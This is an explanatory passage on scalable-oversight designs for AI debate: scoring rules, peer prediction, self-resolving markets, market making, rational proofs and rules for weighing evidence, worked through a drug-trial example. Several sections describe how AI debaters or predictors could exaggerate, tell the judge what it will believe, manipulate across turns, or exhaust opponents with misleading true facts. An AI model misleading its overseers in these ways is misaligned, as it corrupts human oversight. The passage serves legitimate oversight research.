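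The first judge can take advantage of the second's trust by exaggerating. Suppose the second judge adds one new piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. If the first judge honestly says 0.7, the second ends at 0.84 or 0.5, depending on the evidence, and the first judge's expected score is −0.611. If the first says 0.9 instead, the second ends at 0.95 or 0.79, and the first judge's expected score rises to −0.353. Scored against the actual outcome, the same exaggeration would have an expected score of −0.765. Exaggerating raises the score here because two judges who agree with near certainty score better than two who agree on 0.7.

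Hiding the first report from the second judge creates the opposite problem. If the second judge starts from the 50% success rate for drugs in general and sees only its own piece of evidence, the first judge expects the second's final probability to be 0.53 on average. The first judge's best report is then 0.53, even though it believes 0.7. If the second judge has ten such pieces of evidence, the best report is about 0.65.

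The second judge therefore needs a lot of evidence that the first doesn't have. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough new evidence, honesty becomes strictly best, because that evidence outweighs the first judge's report. They assume that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the outcome. Such evidence is hard to get in a debate. If two copies of a model read the same transcript, the second has no new evidence, and a misleading argument is likely to fool both.

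### Scoring judges against each other

When nobody is better informed, a developer can compare the answers of judges of similar standing, a method called peer prediction. The simplest version rewards a judge for matching another judge's answer, but Srinivasan and colleagues explain that this only brings out what everyone already knows. A judge who has noticed something unusual in the data can expect a higher reward for leaving it out of the answer, because the other judge probably missed it.

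Judges can also coordinate on a meaningless answer, such as saying 0.5 to every question. They then always agree, and no judge gains by being the only one to answer differently. The usual fix is to ask many similar questions and check whether the judges' answers vary together, so that giving the same answer every time earns less. Srinivasan and colleagues say that experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results, partly because judges coordinate on meaningless answers.

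Their own proposal, a self-resolving prediction market, combines peer prediction with the better-informed judge:

1. Judges arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier probabilities and some evidence of its own, and then states a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last few judges receive a flat fee.
4. Every other judge earns the difference between its own log score and the previous judge's, with the final judge's probability in place of the outcome.

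Suppose one judge says 0.5 and the next says 0.7. The second judge earns 0.25 if the market closes at 0.9 and loses 0.17 if it closes at 0.4. Repeating the previous number earns nothing, so judges who all say 0.5 get zero, which is less than they would expect to earn by being honest. Judges who report too close to the end get the flat fee, since they might otherwise try to influence the final number.

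Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market. Another equilibrium is for the judges to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", although the researchers consider this less plausible. The proof requires that all judges start from the same probabilities, reason perfectly and have independent evidence. The 2023 paper has no experiments, and in its final paragraph the researchers call empirical tests the most important next step.

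### Market making

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) scores predictions against a human judge's final belief instead of the actual outcome. One model predicts what probability the judge will give at the end of the procedure and is rewarded for accuracy. A second model writes arguments and is rewarded for how far they move that prediction.

Suppose the predictor starts at 0.5 in the drug case. The arguer shows the judge a table from an early trial, and the prediction rises to 0.8. The arguer then points out that many patients dropped out, and the prediction falls to 0.7. If no further argument changes the prediction, the procedure ends. After training, the developer discards the arguer and uses the predictor to answer questions.

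The name comes from a comparison with a market in which a trader can influence the event he is betting on. If he can't profit by influencing it, the price must already allow for everything he could do. Here the event is the judge's final belief, and the trader influences it with arguments. A stable prediction should therefore be what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

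A predictor rewarded in this way has no incentive to say what it knows if the judge won't come to believe it. In the drug case, it may have read all the data and put the chance of success at 0.7. If the judge can only follow enough of the data to reach 0.6, the predictor does best by saying 0.6. Hubinger acknowledges that in market making, as in debate, false arguments may persuade people more than true ones, which would be worse. The suggested defence is to let the arguer question earlier versions of itself and inspect how they work, so that it can be rewarded for exposing its own lies.

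The arguer must also maximize only the reward from its next move. If it planned ahead, it could first show the good results, raising the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, and then reveal the bad ones, lowering it to 0.7. If the predictor didn't anticipate this, the arguer would earn 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0.2 for presenting everything at once. Hubinger thinks developers could detect such planning, and that this would be easier than checking whether a debater is planning across several debates. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, suggests that agents could be denied access to past information to prevent long-term manipulation.

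A commenter on Hubinger's post objects that the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments it has read. In a debate, it only has to decide which of two arguments is better. The debaters then only need to show the judge the parts they disagree about, so they can rely on a far larger argument than it could read.

### Drawing a random sample

For some questions, a developer can produce an outcome on demand. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) imagine a king, Arthur, who can only do quick calculations, and a wizard, Merlin, who can calculate anything but wants to be paid. Arthur asks how many inputs satisfy a logical formula. For the formula "A or B", the answer is three out of four, since the formula is true unless A and B are both false. A formula with 20 variables has about a million possible inputs, and one with 300 has far too many to check.

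The procedure is short:

1. Merlin states a number, and Arthur divides it by the total number of inputs to get a fraction q.
2. Arthur picks one input at random and checks whether it satisfies the formula. If it does, x is 1, and otherwise x is 0.
3. Arthur pays Merlin 2 − 2(q − x)².

This is the Brier score, rescaled so that the payment is always between 0 and 2. Azar and Micali prefer it to the log score because Arthur has a limited budget. If 70% of the inputs satisfy the formula, a random input satisfies it with probability 0.7, and Merlin earns the most on average by stating that fraction. Arthur never checks the total, and he learns almost nothing about it from one input, so he relies entirely on Merlin's desire for money.

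Azar and Micali prove that a single message from Merlin is enough for Arthur to solve any problem in #P, the class of problems about counting solutions. With many rounds of messages, Arthur can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues showed a judge can solve with debate. Unlike a debater, Merlin has no opponent to expose his mistakes.

The same method would suit the debaters in the first section who had to count the items in a very long range that met some condition, because a developer could pick one item at random and check it. The method wouldn't help with the drug trial, because nobody can draw a random sample from the ways the trial might turn out. It could help with a question about the early trials, such as what fraction of patients missed a dose, if the developer can look up the record of one patient chosen at random.

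The reward for precision can be tiny. If Merlin's fraction is off by e, he loses 2e² on average, so saying 0.71 instead of 0.70 costs him 0.0002. With 20 variables, miscounting by one input changes the fraction by about one in a million. Even if Arthur raised the maximum payment to $1 million, that error would cost Merlin less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. The log score has the same problem, because its penalty for small errors also shrinks with the square of the error.

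Merlin gets the exact count anyway, because calculating takes him no effort. A real AI system that could estimate the fraction with little computation would gain almost nothing by calculating it exactly. Such small differences in score would also be hard to detect in training. If it takes a hundred outcomes to tell reliably that 0.7 scores better than 0.9, it takes about 40,000 to tell that 0.7 scores better than 0.71.

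Asking several questions makes the rewards even smaller. Merlin might lie about the first question if that let him earn more on the second. Azar and Micali prevent this by making the later rewards total less than the smallest loss from a lie. With 20 variables and payments between 0 and 1, a perfect answer to the second question would earn about one trillionth as much as a perfect answer to the first.

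## How can two debaters argue over a number and be paid for it?

A proper scoring rule gives the judge a reason to report its credence, but the debaters still decide what the judge hears. The smallest change to the win-or-lose game is to keep Alice arguing "yes" and Bob arguing "no", but pay them according to the judge's final probability of "yes". If that probability is q, Alice earns q and Bob earns 1 − q.

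### A tug-of-war over the judge

This is the earlier zero-sum graded score on a different scale. Alice still wants the judge's number to be 1, and Bob still wants it to be 0. Neither has any reason to stop at 0.7, so the judge will settle on 0.7 only if their arguments happen to balance there.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* studies this balance in a model where debaters can reveal only true facts, each has a fixed number of turns, and the judge updates correctly on every fact. Suppose the judge in the drug debate starts at even odds and the files contain three relevant facts. The first is 3.5 times as likely if the trial will succeed as if it will fail, and the second is twice as likely. The third is three times as likely if the trial will fail as if it will succeed. If the facts are independent given the outcome, each one multiplies or divides the odds by its ratio, so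 someone who knows all three puts the odds of success at 3.5 × 2 / 3, or 7 to 3, which is a credence of 0.7.

With two turns each, Alice reveals her two facts, Bob reveals his one and then something irrelevant, and the judge ends at a probability of 0.7. With one turn each, both reveal their strongest fact and the judge ends at 0.54. In this model, the judge reaches the honest answer when the evidence that each side leaves unsaid has equal weight, and the simplest way to ensure this is to let both sides present all their evidence.

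Some questions need more evidence on one side than on the other. Suppose all ten clinics in an early trial kept complete records, and the debate is over whether they did. The judge gives each clinic an even chance of having complete records. If Alice has five turns, she can vouch for only five clinics, which leaves the judge at 1/32, or about 3%. Bob only has to use his turns on something else. On other questions, the judge may swing between near certainty of one answer and near certainty of the other with every new fact. Developers can at least detect these swings by asking judges for their opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues suggest.

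Some evidence suggests that having an opponent matters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters trained to win, although nobody supplied correct answers for that training. It found no such improvement from training a lone "consultant" to persuade the judge. But accuracy here means picking the right answer, so the result doesn't show whether opposing arguments would balance out at the right probability.

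The usual measures of success can also mislead when the answer is uncertain. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes scoring an agent by the logarithm of the probability the judge gives its answer, and rating a protocol by how much higher the agent scores when arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the difference is about 0.29. Suppose the questions are whether drugs with a 70% chance of success will succeed, and the true answer is whichever outcome occurs. A judge that always gives success a probability of 0.7 produces an average difference of 0.34, while one that always gives it 0.99 produces 1.84. A developer who chose protocols by this measure would end up with overconfident judges.

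### Kosoy's variant

In the discussion under abramdemski's post, Vanessa Kosoy adapts the payment to debates where the debaters choose their own answers. The judge states a probability p₁ that the first debater's answer is correct and a probability p₂ that the second's is. The first debater earns p₁ − p₂ and the second earns p₂ − p₁. If the first says "yes", the second says "no", and the judge's final probabilities are 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", the first earns 0.4 and the second earns −0.4.

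But if both debaters think success is more likely than failure, both will say "yes" and earn zero whatever the judge believes. Letting them answer with numbers doesn't help, because the judge would have to say how likely "70%" is to be correct. For the drug question, Kosoy's payment works best if the developer assigns the sides.

Kosoy also worries that a judge who keeps seeing good answers will stop scrutinizing them. In her remedy, two systems write answers and two others debate which answer is better. A coin flip, hidden from the judge and the debaters, makes one of the writers the proponent. The proponent earns the probability the judge assigns to its answer, and the other writer loses the same amount. The other writer therefore has an incentive to produce an attractive decoy, and the judge has to keep scrutinizing the answers because it doesn't know which one is the decoy. Kosoy points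 out that this fails if the debaters can look inside the writers and prove which one is the proponent.

### Can an honest judge pay debaters properly?

In all of these games, the judge's probability both informs the user and determines what the debaters are paid. abramdemski doubts that an honest probability is a good basis for paying them. Suppose Alice catches Bob lying about a table from an early trial. An honest judge should change its probability only as far as the lie is evidence about the drug, and it may be hardly any evidence, in which case Bob loses almost nothing for having lied.

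abramdemski's main example is a long list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two at a time. A debater who claims that the total is 92 is supposed to state the total of each half. The opponent picks the half that is wrong, and they keep dividing until the judge can check a single sum. A judge who distrusts both debaters sees a pile of unverified claims and one small sum, which says little about the total. A judge who trusts the first speaker believes the 92 without any of this. In neither case does a debater earn anything by splitting the list. abramdemski also considers making the first debater caught in a falsehood lose, but a debater who never says anything checkable would be safe.

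Paul Christiano replies that the judge should treat an unchallenged statement according to how much time is left. If there is still time to argue about it, the judge should assume that the speaker could have defended it for that long. If time has run out, the judge should make its best guess. When a debater challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement, and under the rules Barnes and colleagues were using at the end of 2019, the judge decided on that dispute alone. Christiano expects debaters who give reasons to beat those who don't, and false reasons to fail once opponents learn to challenge them. He accepts that the judge's assumption is wrong early in training, and he calls it an open research question how much a judge can infer from a statement that would survive a challenge.

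That open question is most of the problem in the drug debate. "Patients in the first trial improved" and "many patients dropped out" are both true, and any challenge to either would fail. Christiano's rule gives the judge a reason to believe both statements, but no way to decide whether together they support a probability of 0.6 or 0.8.

Christiano also mentions newer rules, under which a debater is penalized for an untenable claim and the debate then returns to the original question. Such a penalty could separate the judge's two jobs, punishing lies and estimating the probability. If Bob has to pay Alice a fine for the lie about the table, the game stays zero-sum and the judge can leave its probability at 0.7. If the judge punished Bob by raising its probability to 0.8 instead, the user would get the wrong number.

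### Paying for the better number

Alternatively, the debaters can state the numbers themselves. Alice names a and Bob names b, and after the company publishes the result, each earns the difference between the other's Brier loss and its own. Witkowski and colleagues credit the idea of paying forecasters by score differences to Kilgour and Gerchak (2004). If x is the outcome, Alice earns

(b − x)² − (a − x)²,

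and Bob earns the same amount with the opposite sign. If the honest credence is c, each debater's expected Brier loss is the squared distance from c plus a term that is the same for both. That term cancels, so Alice expects to gain

(b − c)² − (a − c)².

Alice controls only the part that contains a, which is smallest when a = c, whatever Bob says. Naming the honest credence is therefore a dominant strategy for her, even though the game is zero-sum, and the same reasoning applies to Bob.

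Suppose the honest credence is 0.7, Alice says 0.7 and Bob says 1. Alice loses 0.09 if the trial succeeds and gains 0.51 if it fails, so her average gain is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.09. Bob still has the closer number 70% of the time, as in the contest where the closer number wins, but now he gains only 0.09 when the drug succeeds and loses 0.51 when it fails.

Honesty remains best even if Bob knows more than Alice. Suppose he has seen the result and always names it exactly. Alice then loses 0.21 on average if she honestly says 0.7, and 0.30 if she says 1. This holds because the payment subtracts Bob's score. Witkowski and colleagues show that honesty can stop being best if the payment multiplies instead. Suppose Alice's payment is her own score times the number Bob named. If Bob has seen the result, he names 0 whenever the drug fails, so Alice earns nothing in those cases whatever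 she said. Her answer affects her payment only when the drug succeeds, so she does best by saying 1.

The difference also rewards knowledge. A debater who has read the data gains an average of 0.06 per drug against a rival who says 0.5 for every drug, because the debater's Brier loss is 0.19 and the rival's is 0.25, as in the earlier example.

### Naming a price

A simpler game needs only one number. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if the trial succeeds. Alice names a price, and Bob decides whether to buy a ticket from her or sell one to her at that price. This is like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

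If both debaters put the chance of success at 0.7, a ticket that pays $1 on success is worth 70 cents. If Alice sets the price at 80 cents, Bob sells, and if she sets it at 60 cents, he buys. Either way, he expects to gain 10 cents at her expense. Alice expects to lose the difference between her price and the honest credence, so she does best by naming 0.7, where she expects to lose nothing.

This gives her more reason to be precise than the Brier score does. Setting a price of 0.71 instead of 0.70 costs her a cent on average, while saying 0.71 under the score difference, with a scale of $1, costs her a hundredth of a cent.

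The game works less well when the debaters know different things. Suppose Alice's credence is 0.7, but Bob has also seen interim results. Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that these have moved him to 0.9 and a 40% chance that they have moved him to 0.4. If she names 0.7, she expects to lose 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 24 cents. If she names 0.9, she loses only when Bob is at 0.4, which costs her 20 cents on average, so she names 0.9. Her loss is the absolute distance from Bob's credence, and as Witkowski and colleagues note, people scored on absolute error do best to report the median of what they expect, while people scored on squared error do best to report the mean. If Bob already knows the outcome, the median is 1 whenever Alice's credence is above 0.5, so she names 1 and exaggerates as much as she would in a win-or-lose contest.

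Now suppose Alice knows more than Bob. She has read the data and puts the probability at 0.7, while Bob puts it at 0.5 and doesn't try to learn anything from her price. If she names a price of 51 cents, Bob thinks the ticket is overpriced and sells her one, and she gains 19 cents on average. At the honest price of 70 cents, she would gain nothing on average. Bob can protect himself by choosing his side with a coin flip, but then Alice breaks even on average at every price and has no reason to name the honest one.

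The score difference avoids both problems because it is algebraically the same as a bet in which the debater with the higher number buys tickets from the other. The price is halfway between their numbers, and the quantity is twice the gap between them. When Alice says 0.7 and Bob says 1, Bob buys 0.6 of a ticket at a price of 85 cents per full ticket, and his expected loss is 9 cents if Alice's number is right. Alice can't protect herself by setting a low price, because her number also determines how much she buys or sells.

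### When only one debater can win

Some training methods record only which debater won. A fixed rule for choosing the winner can't make honesty strictly best, so Witkowski and colleagues hold a lottery after the outcome is known. With two debaters and the Brier score, Alice wins with probability

½ + ½ × [(b − x)² − (a − x)²].

Alice's chance of winning increases with the score difference, so whatever maximizes the difference also maximizes her chance of winning. The table shows how she fares under three payments when she says 0.7, Bob says 1 and the honest credence is 0.7.

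| Payment | Trial succeeds | Trial fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer number wins | Alice loses | Alice wins | wins 30% of the time |
| Score difference | −0.09 | +0.51 | +0.09 |
| Lottery | wins 45.5% of the time | wins 75.5% of the time | wins 54.5% of the time |

Keeping both forecasters honest means that the better one often loses. Alice wins only slightly more than half the time, even though she is exactly right and Bob is badly overconfident. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other honest contest between two forecasters over one event can do better. They also prove that the scores have to be bounded, which rules out the logarithmic score.

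Asking more questions makes the better forecaster more likely to win. In their second design, each event has its own lottery, and the forecaster who wins the most lotteries takes the prize. If Alice and Bob repeated their two forecasts for each of 100 independent trials, Alice would win about 82% of the time, and with 1,000 trials she would almost always win. This design keeps forecasters honest only if they believe the events' outcomes are independent. Two trials of similar drugs could easily violate that condition.

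A developer who can use any number as a reward can use the score difference, which gives the same incentive as the lottery without the extra noise.

### When the judge's belief replaces the outcome

If the outcome will never be known, a developer might use the judge's final probability q instead and pay Alice (b − q)² − (a − q)². Each debater then does best by predicting where the judge will end up, as in market making. In the example with three facts, if each debater has one turn, the judge will end at 0.54, so both debaters should say 0.54 even though both believe 0.7.

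The debaters can also influence the judge's final probability, which is what they are predicting. Suppose Alice has said 0.7 and Bob has said 0.6. If the judge ends at 0.7, Alice earns 0.01. If she can push the judge to 1, she earns 0.07, because although her number is then further off, Bob's is even further off. So once the numbers are fixed, they are back in the tug-of-war, with the debater who gave the higher number arguing for "yes" and the other for "no".

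*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* uses plain distances instead of squared ones, so Alice gains nothing by pushing the judge beyond her own number. But the debaters still predict the judge, and they should name numbers within the range where the judge could end up, depending on who speaks last. Suppose the judge ends at 0.8 if the debater pushing up speaks last, and at 0.5 if the other does. If Alice says 0.7 and Bob says 0.6, whoever speaks last gains 0.1.

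The paper suggests checking whether reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot. If it does, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues mention compensating for the order as in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points. That would make the game fairer, but the judge would still end at 0.5 or 0.8 depending on who spoke last.

### What the arguments are for

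When the outcome determines the payment, the arguments don't affect it. Alice can say 0.7, stop talking and wait for the trial. Arguing may even cost her money. If her probability is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.5, she expects to gain 0.04, but if she first shows him the table that convinced her, he will say 0.7 too and she will gain nothing. A developer who only wanted a number could train a forecaster and skip the debate.

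The arguments are meant for the person who has to use the number. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the aim is for debaters to raise the best relevant arguments so that people can make calibrated decisions. Good arguments matter most when two debaters name different numbers, or when nobody can check the answer soon, as with a policy's effects over fifty years. Paying debaters for their numbers doesn't encourage good arguments, so they need to be paid separately for their arguments.

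One option is to pay debaters for each argument according to how much it improves the judge's Brier score. Suppose Bob reveals the dropouts and the judge moves from 0.95 to 0.7, which is the honest credence. Bob earns 0.0625 on average. If he instead made a misleading argument that moved the judge from 0.7 to 0.4, he would lose 0.09 on average. Srinivasan and colleagues' market pays judges for improving on the previous report in much the same way. But the payments are noisy, because the drug succeeds 70% of the time, and Bob then loses 0.0875 for a good argument. He comes out ahead on average only because he gains much more when the drug fails. Another problem is that when two facts matter mainly in combination, the debater who reveals the second one gets most of the credit.

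Another option is to score the judge against outcomes, where they exist, and reward the debaters according to the judge's probability. A 2023 update on debate research at Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which the debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which norms of argument lead it to accurate judgments. The judge reads the whole exchange instead of settling a single disputed point. It can learn to give less weight to selective tables if they have misled it before, which reduces Alice's reward for showing one.

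## What happens when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence?

Settling one disputed point is much easier for a judge than weighing a whole exchange, so the 2018 design lets a debater win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. This rule works well for proofs but badly for the drug trial, where the case for success rests on many weak pieces of evidence.

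### Why one flaw is enough

Human debating competitions penalize speakers for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered, as Irving and colleagues point out, and this makes debates long. Suppose a claim rests on ten reasons, each of those rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten. A full discussion would cover a thousand lines of argument. Under the one-refutation rule, the debaters follow only one line to the end, starting with the reason they disagree about most, then taking the most disputed reason for that one, and so on. They can't change course partway through. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses.

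The rule is sound when the conclusion needs every step. If Alice gives an eight-step proof and step five is wrong, the proof fails even if the other seven steps are correct.

A case built on many independent pieces of evidence can stay strong after one is refuted. The likelihood ratio of a fact is how many times more probable the fact is if the drug will succeed than if it will fail. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and Alice has eight independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they bring the odds of success to 2⁸, or 256 to 1, which is a probability of 0.996. If Bob shows that one of them is false, he wins under the one-refutation rule, even though the odds are still 128 to 1, a probability of 0.992. He would have to refute all eight to bring the judge back to 0.5.

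Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find the rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one. When a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, the judge could be right to do so.

### Stating the strength of each point

Irving and colleagues saw this problem and suggested a remedy. When an argument combines several weak sources of evidence, the debaters have to state their confidence in each point, and an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker overstated it. They don't spell out the rules, but one natural version has debaters state likelihood ratios. An exchange about the drug might then go as follows:

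1. Alice says that the drug met its goal in the first small trial, and gives this fact a likelihood ratio of 3.5.
2. Bob objects that the trial had only 40 patients, and that useless drugs often pass such trials by luck.
3. Alice replies that her number allows for luck. Among drugs that went on to succeed, 70% had passed a trial like this one. Among drugs that went on to fail, 20% had. The ratio is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5.
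4. Bob has to show that one of these percentages is wrong, or drop the objection.

Bob's objection is true but irrelevant because Alice stated a number. If she hadn't, it would have counted as a refutation, since a small trial doesn't prove that a drug works.

Suppose Alice had claimed a ratio of 10 instead. Bob could then cite the 20% himself and win the point. The correction would also matter to the user. If a second trial multiplies the odds by 2 and the dropouts divide them by 3, as in the earlier example with three facts, Alice's exaggeration would leave the judge at a probability of 0.87, and the honest ratio would bring it back to 0.7.

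Bob also needs to be able to attack numbers that are too low. Alice could give honest ratios for both trials, admit that many patients dropped out, and say that this divides the odds by only 1.5. The judge would end at a probability of 0.82, even though Alice hasn't overstated any of the evidence in her favor.

The remedy is easiest to apply when records exist. Alice got her percentages by counting past drugs. If her next fact is that the lead scientist has just bought shares in the company, there may be no past cases to count, and one honest debater could put the ratio at 1.5 while another puts it at 3. Some later protocols have the opponent supply such probabilities, and small exaggerations spread over many points are harder to expose than a single large one. Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before anyone relied on debates like these, because people often find probabilistic arguments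 hard to judge.

### Facts that overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the facts are independent given the outcome. Suppose Alice's eight facts are reports from eight doctors who say their patients improved, and each report on its own has a ratio of 2. If the doctors saw different patients and never conferred, the odds are 256 to 1. If all eight copied the same company summary, the judge has heard one fact eight times, and the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. In both cases Alice has stated the strength of every report correctly, so Bob can't beat her by attacking any one of them. The rules must therefore let him attack the way she combined them.

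One solution is to state each ratio given the facts already on the table. The first report still gets a 2. The second gets

P(second report | success, first report) / P(second report | failure, first report),

which is 1 if both doctors copied the summary. Multiplication is then always correct, and Bob again has a single number to attack. But such numbers are harder to check. A developer may know how often drugs succeed after one favorable report, and have no record at all of drugs with eight favorable reports from a common source.

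Facts can also be stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose one file shows that group A improved more than group B, and another shows that group A took the drug. Each file alone is useless, so its likelihood ratio is 1, but together they show that the patients on the drug did better. If Alice presented each fact with only the weight it has alone, the judge would learn nothing from her.

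### Checking a sum

Irving and colleagues also raise a more general doubt, that many judgments require combining different lines of evidence while a debate follows only one. They suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, until the debate narrows to a single consideration. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure it works in general.

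Independent evidence does combine by addition if the debaters use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 2, even odds are 0 and each of Alice's eight facts adds 1, for a total of 8. Suppose she claims 11 instead, or odds of 2,048 to 1. Bob can expose the error by halving, as in abramdemski's example of the long list of numbers. Alice splits the 11 into 4 for one half of the facts and 7 for the other, then the 7 into 2 and 5, and the 5 into 1 and 4. She is then claiming that a single fact multiplies the odds of success by 16, and the judge can check that claim without checking the others.

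Each split halves the number of facts, so a dispute over a thousand patient records takes about ten splits. Irving and colleagues note that statistical arguments can't be shorter than this, even when the question is about an average. At every step, the judge also has to understand which group of records the debaters mean.

An honest debater can fail this procedure if the facts overlap. The eight doctors all copied one summary, so the first four reports are worth 1, the last four are worth 1, and all eight together are also worth 1. If Alice stated these three values truthfully, a judge who checked her addition would find it wrong. To pass the check, she would have to say that the last four reports add 0 once the judge knows the first four.

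### Why short debates favor strong facts

Even if every fact is independent and every stated ratio is right, the debaters may run out of turns. Kovařík and Carey study this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, the model described earlier in which debaters reveal true facts to a judge who updates correctly on each one. They leave lies out because the judge can check any single fact, so a debater whose opponent could point out a lie would do better not to tell it. If Alice answers a, Bob answers b and the judge's final probability is q, Alice earns

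|q − b| − |q − a|,

and Bob earns the same amount with the opposite sign.

When the facts are independent, each debater does best to reveal its strongest facts, whatever the other does and whoever speaks first. With N turns each, the judge's final log-odds are

starting log-odds + Alice's N strongest facts − Bob's N strongest facts.

Kovařík and Carey prove that in the only equilibrium, both debaters answer with the corresponding probability. The debate's answer therefore differs from the honest one by the difference in weight between the evidence Alice leaves out and the evidence Bob leaves out.

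That difference can be very large when one side has many weak facts and the other has a few strong ones. Suppose Alice has her eight facts, each with a ratio of 2, and Bob has two facts that are each 10.5 times as likely if the drug will fail. The honest odds are 256 to 110 in Alice's favor, a credence of 0.7. Once Bob has used his two facts, he fills his remaining turns with irrelevant ones.

| Turns each | Odds of success to failure | Judge's final probability |
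|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 10.5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 4 to 110 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 16 to 110 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 64 to 110 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 256 to 110 | 0.70 |

With two turns each, Bob can present his whole case, but Alice can present only a quarter of hers. If she honestly answered 0.7 and Bob answered 0.04, she would lose 0.66. So although both debaters believe the probability is 0.7, they both do best by answering 0.04. This result is worse than with one turn each, so a developer can't assume that every extra turn helps.

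A judge who knows how many relevant facts exist can at least tell that something may be missing. If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge also learns an upper limit on how strong the rest can be. After two turns each, six of the ten facts are still unsaid, and any that favor success have a ratio of at most 2. Together they could multiply the odds by up to 64, so the honest answer could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.7. In this example it is at the top of that range.

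In this model, the judge reaches the honest answer if the question depends on at most N facts and each debater has N turns, because either debater can reveal every fact alone. With N + 1 facts, the result can be as wrong as possible. This can happen when facts matter only in combination, like the two files about group A. If Alice has time to reveal only one file and Bob talks about something else, the judge stays at 0.5 even though the two files together would settle the question.

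A debater can also use up the opponent's turns with true but misleading facts. Suppose Bob reveals that the freezer holding the trial's blood samples broke down, which would normally make the results worthless. Alice has to spend a turn revealing that the staff had moved the samples the day before. Together, the two facts leave the results as reliable as they seemed before. But if Bob has more such facts than Alice has turns, at least one goes unanswered, and the judge ends up believing something false, such as that the samples spoiled. Kovařík and Carey describe a worse version in which one misleading fact takes several turns to explain away.

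They also find a more hopeful case, in which the debaters reveal measurements one binary digit at a time. If each measurement can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, 16 turns each are enough to reduce the error to a sixteenth of the largest possible difference. This result doesn't apply to the drug example, because Alice's eighth fact matters as much as her first.

The obvious fix is to let Alice say "I have eight facts of this strength" in one turn, and let Bob challenge the claim. The debaters in the model can't do this because they can only reveal single facts. Kovařík and Carey consider high-level claims like this an especially promising extension, and suggest modelling them with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts bear on which others. They warn that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use.

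### Judging how much is left unsaid

Under some rules, a judge can find out which side has more evidence without hearing most of it. Heckett and Conitzer show this in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* with the example of a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have tended to coincide with higher or lower productivity. The politician knows that 32 of the 40 past increases support one side and 8 support the other, but not which side has the 32. Two economists who know every case argue for opposite sides, and each may submit four examples, which the politician checks.

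Both economists can easily find four examples, so the politician learns nothing from the examples alone. But suppose he announces beforehand that he will be more impressed by examples from countries with seven letters in their names. Because this criterion has nothing to do with wages, an economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit it than an economist with 8.

A more systematic rule is to rank all possible sets of four examples at random, publish the ranking, and declare whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set the winner. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four, and the other can form only 70. The wrong side wins only if it holds the best-ranked set, which happens with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If each economist submitted one example instead of four, the same rule would fail 20% of the time.

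If the economists know each other's examples, the politician can do even better. He highlights a small random selection of sets, sized so that the stronger side has about 162 of them on average and the weaker side usually has none. A highlighted set beats an ordinary one. If both sides submit highlighted sets, a coin he flipped in advance for that pair decides the winner. The stronger side knows the results and has many sets to choose from, so it can almost always find one that wins. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

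This can even produce a probability. Once the politician knows that 32 of the 40 increases went with higher productivity, he can estimate a chance of about 0.8 that a similar future increase will too. But he can do so only because he knew the split was 32 to 8. If it had been 22 to 18, the ranking rule would pick the wrong side 29% of the time.

The rules also count arguments instead of weighing them. In the drug debate, Alice has eight facts to Bob's two, so a judge who learned only the counts would favor her. If Bob's facts were each 20 times as likely under failure as under success, the honest credence would fall to 0.39, but the judge would still favor Alice. There are also practical obstacles. In the wage example, the politician recognizes 200 historical periods that the economists might draw from, so a complete rule is a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. For debates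 in general, Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

### How people weigh weak evidence

So far the judge has combined evidence perfectly, but human judges make systematic mistakes. One is to neglect base rates, which means considering only the evidence about a particular case and ignoring how common such cases are. Suppose only 10% of drugs for some disease succeed, and a new one passes an early trial, a result with a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Its chance of success is now 0.28. A judge who forgets the 10% and starts from even odds will say 0.78.

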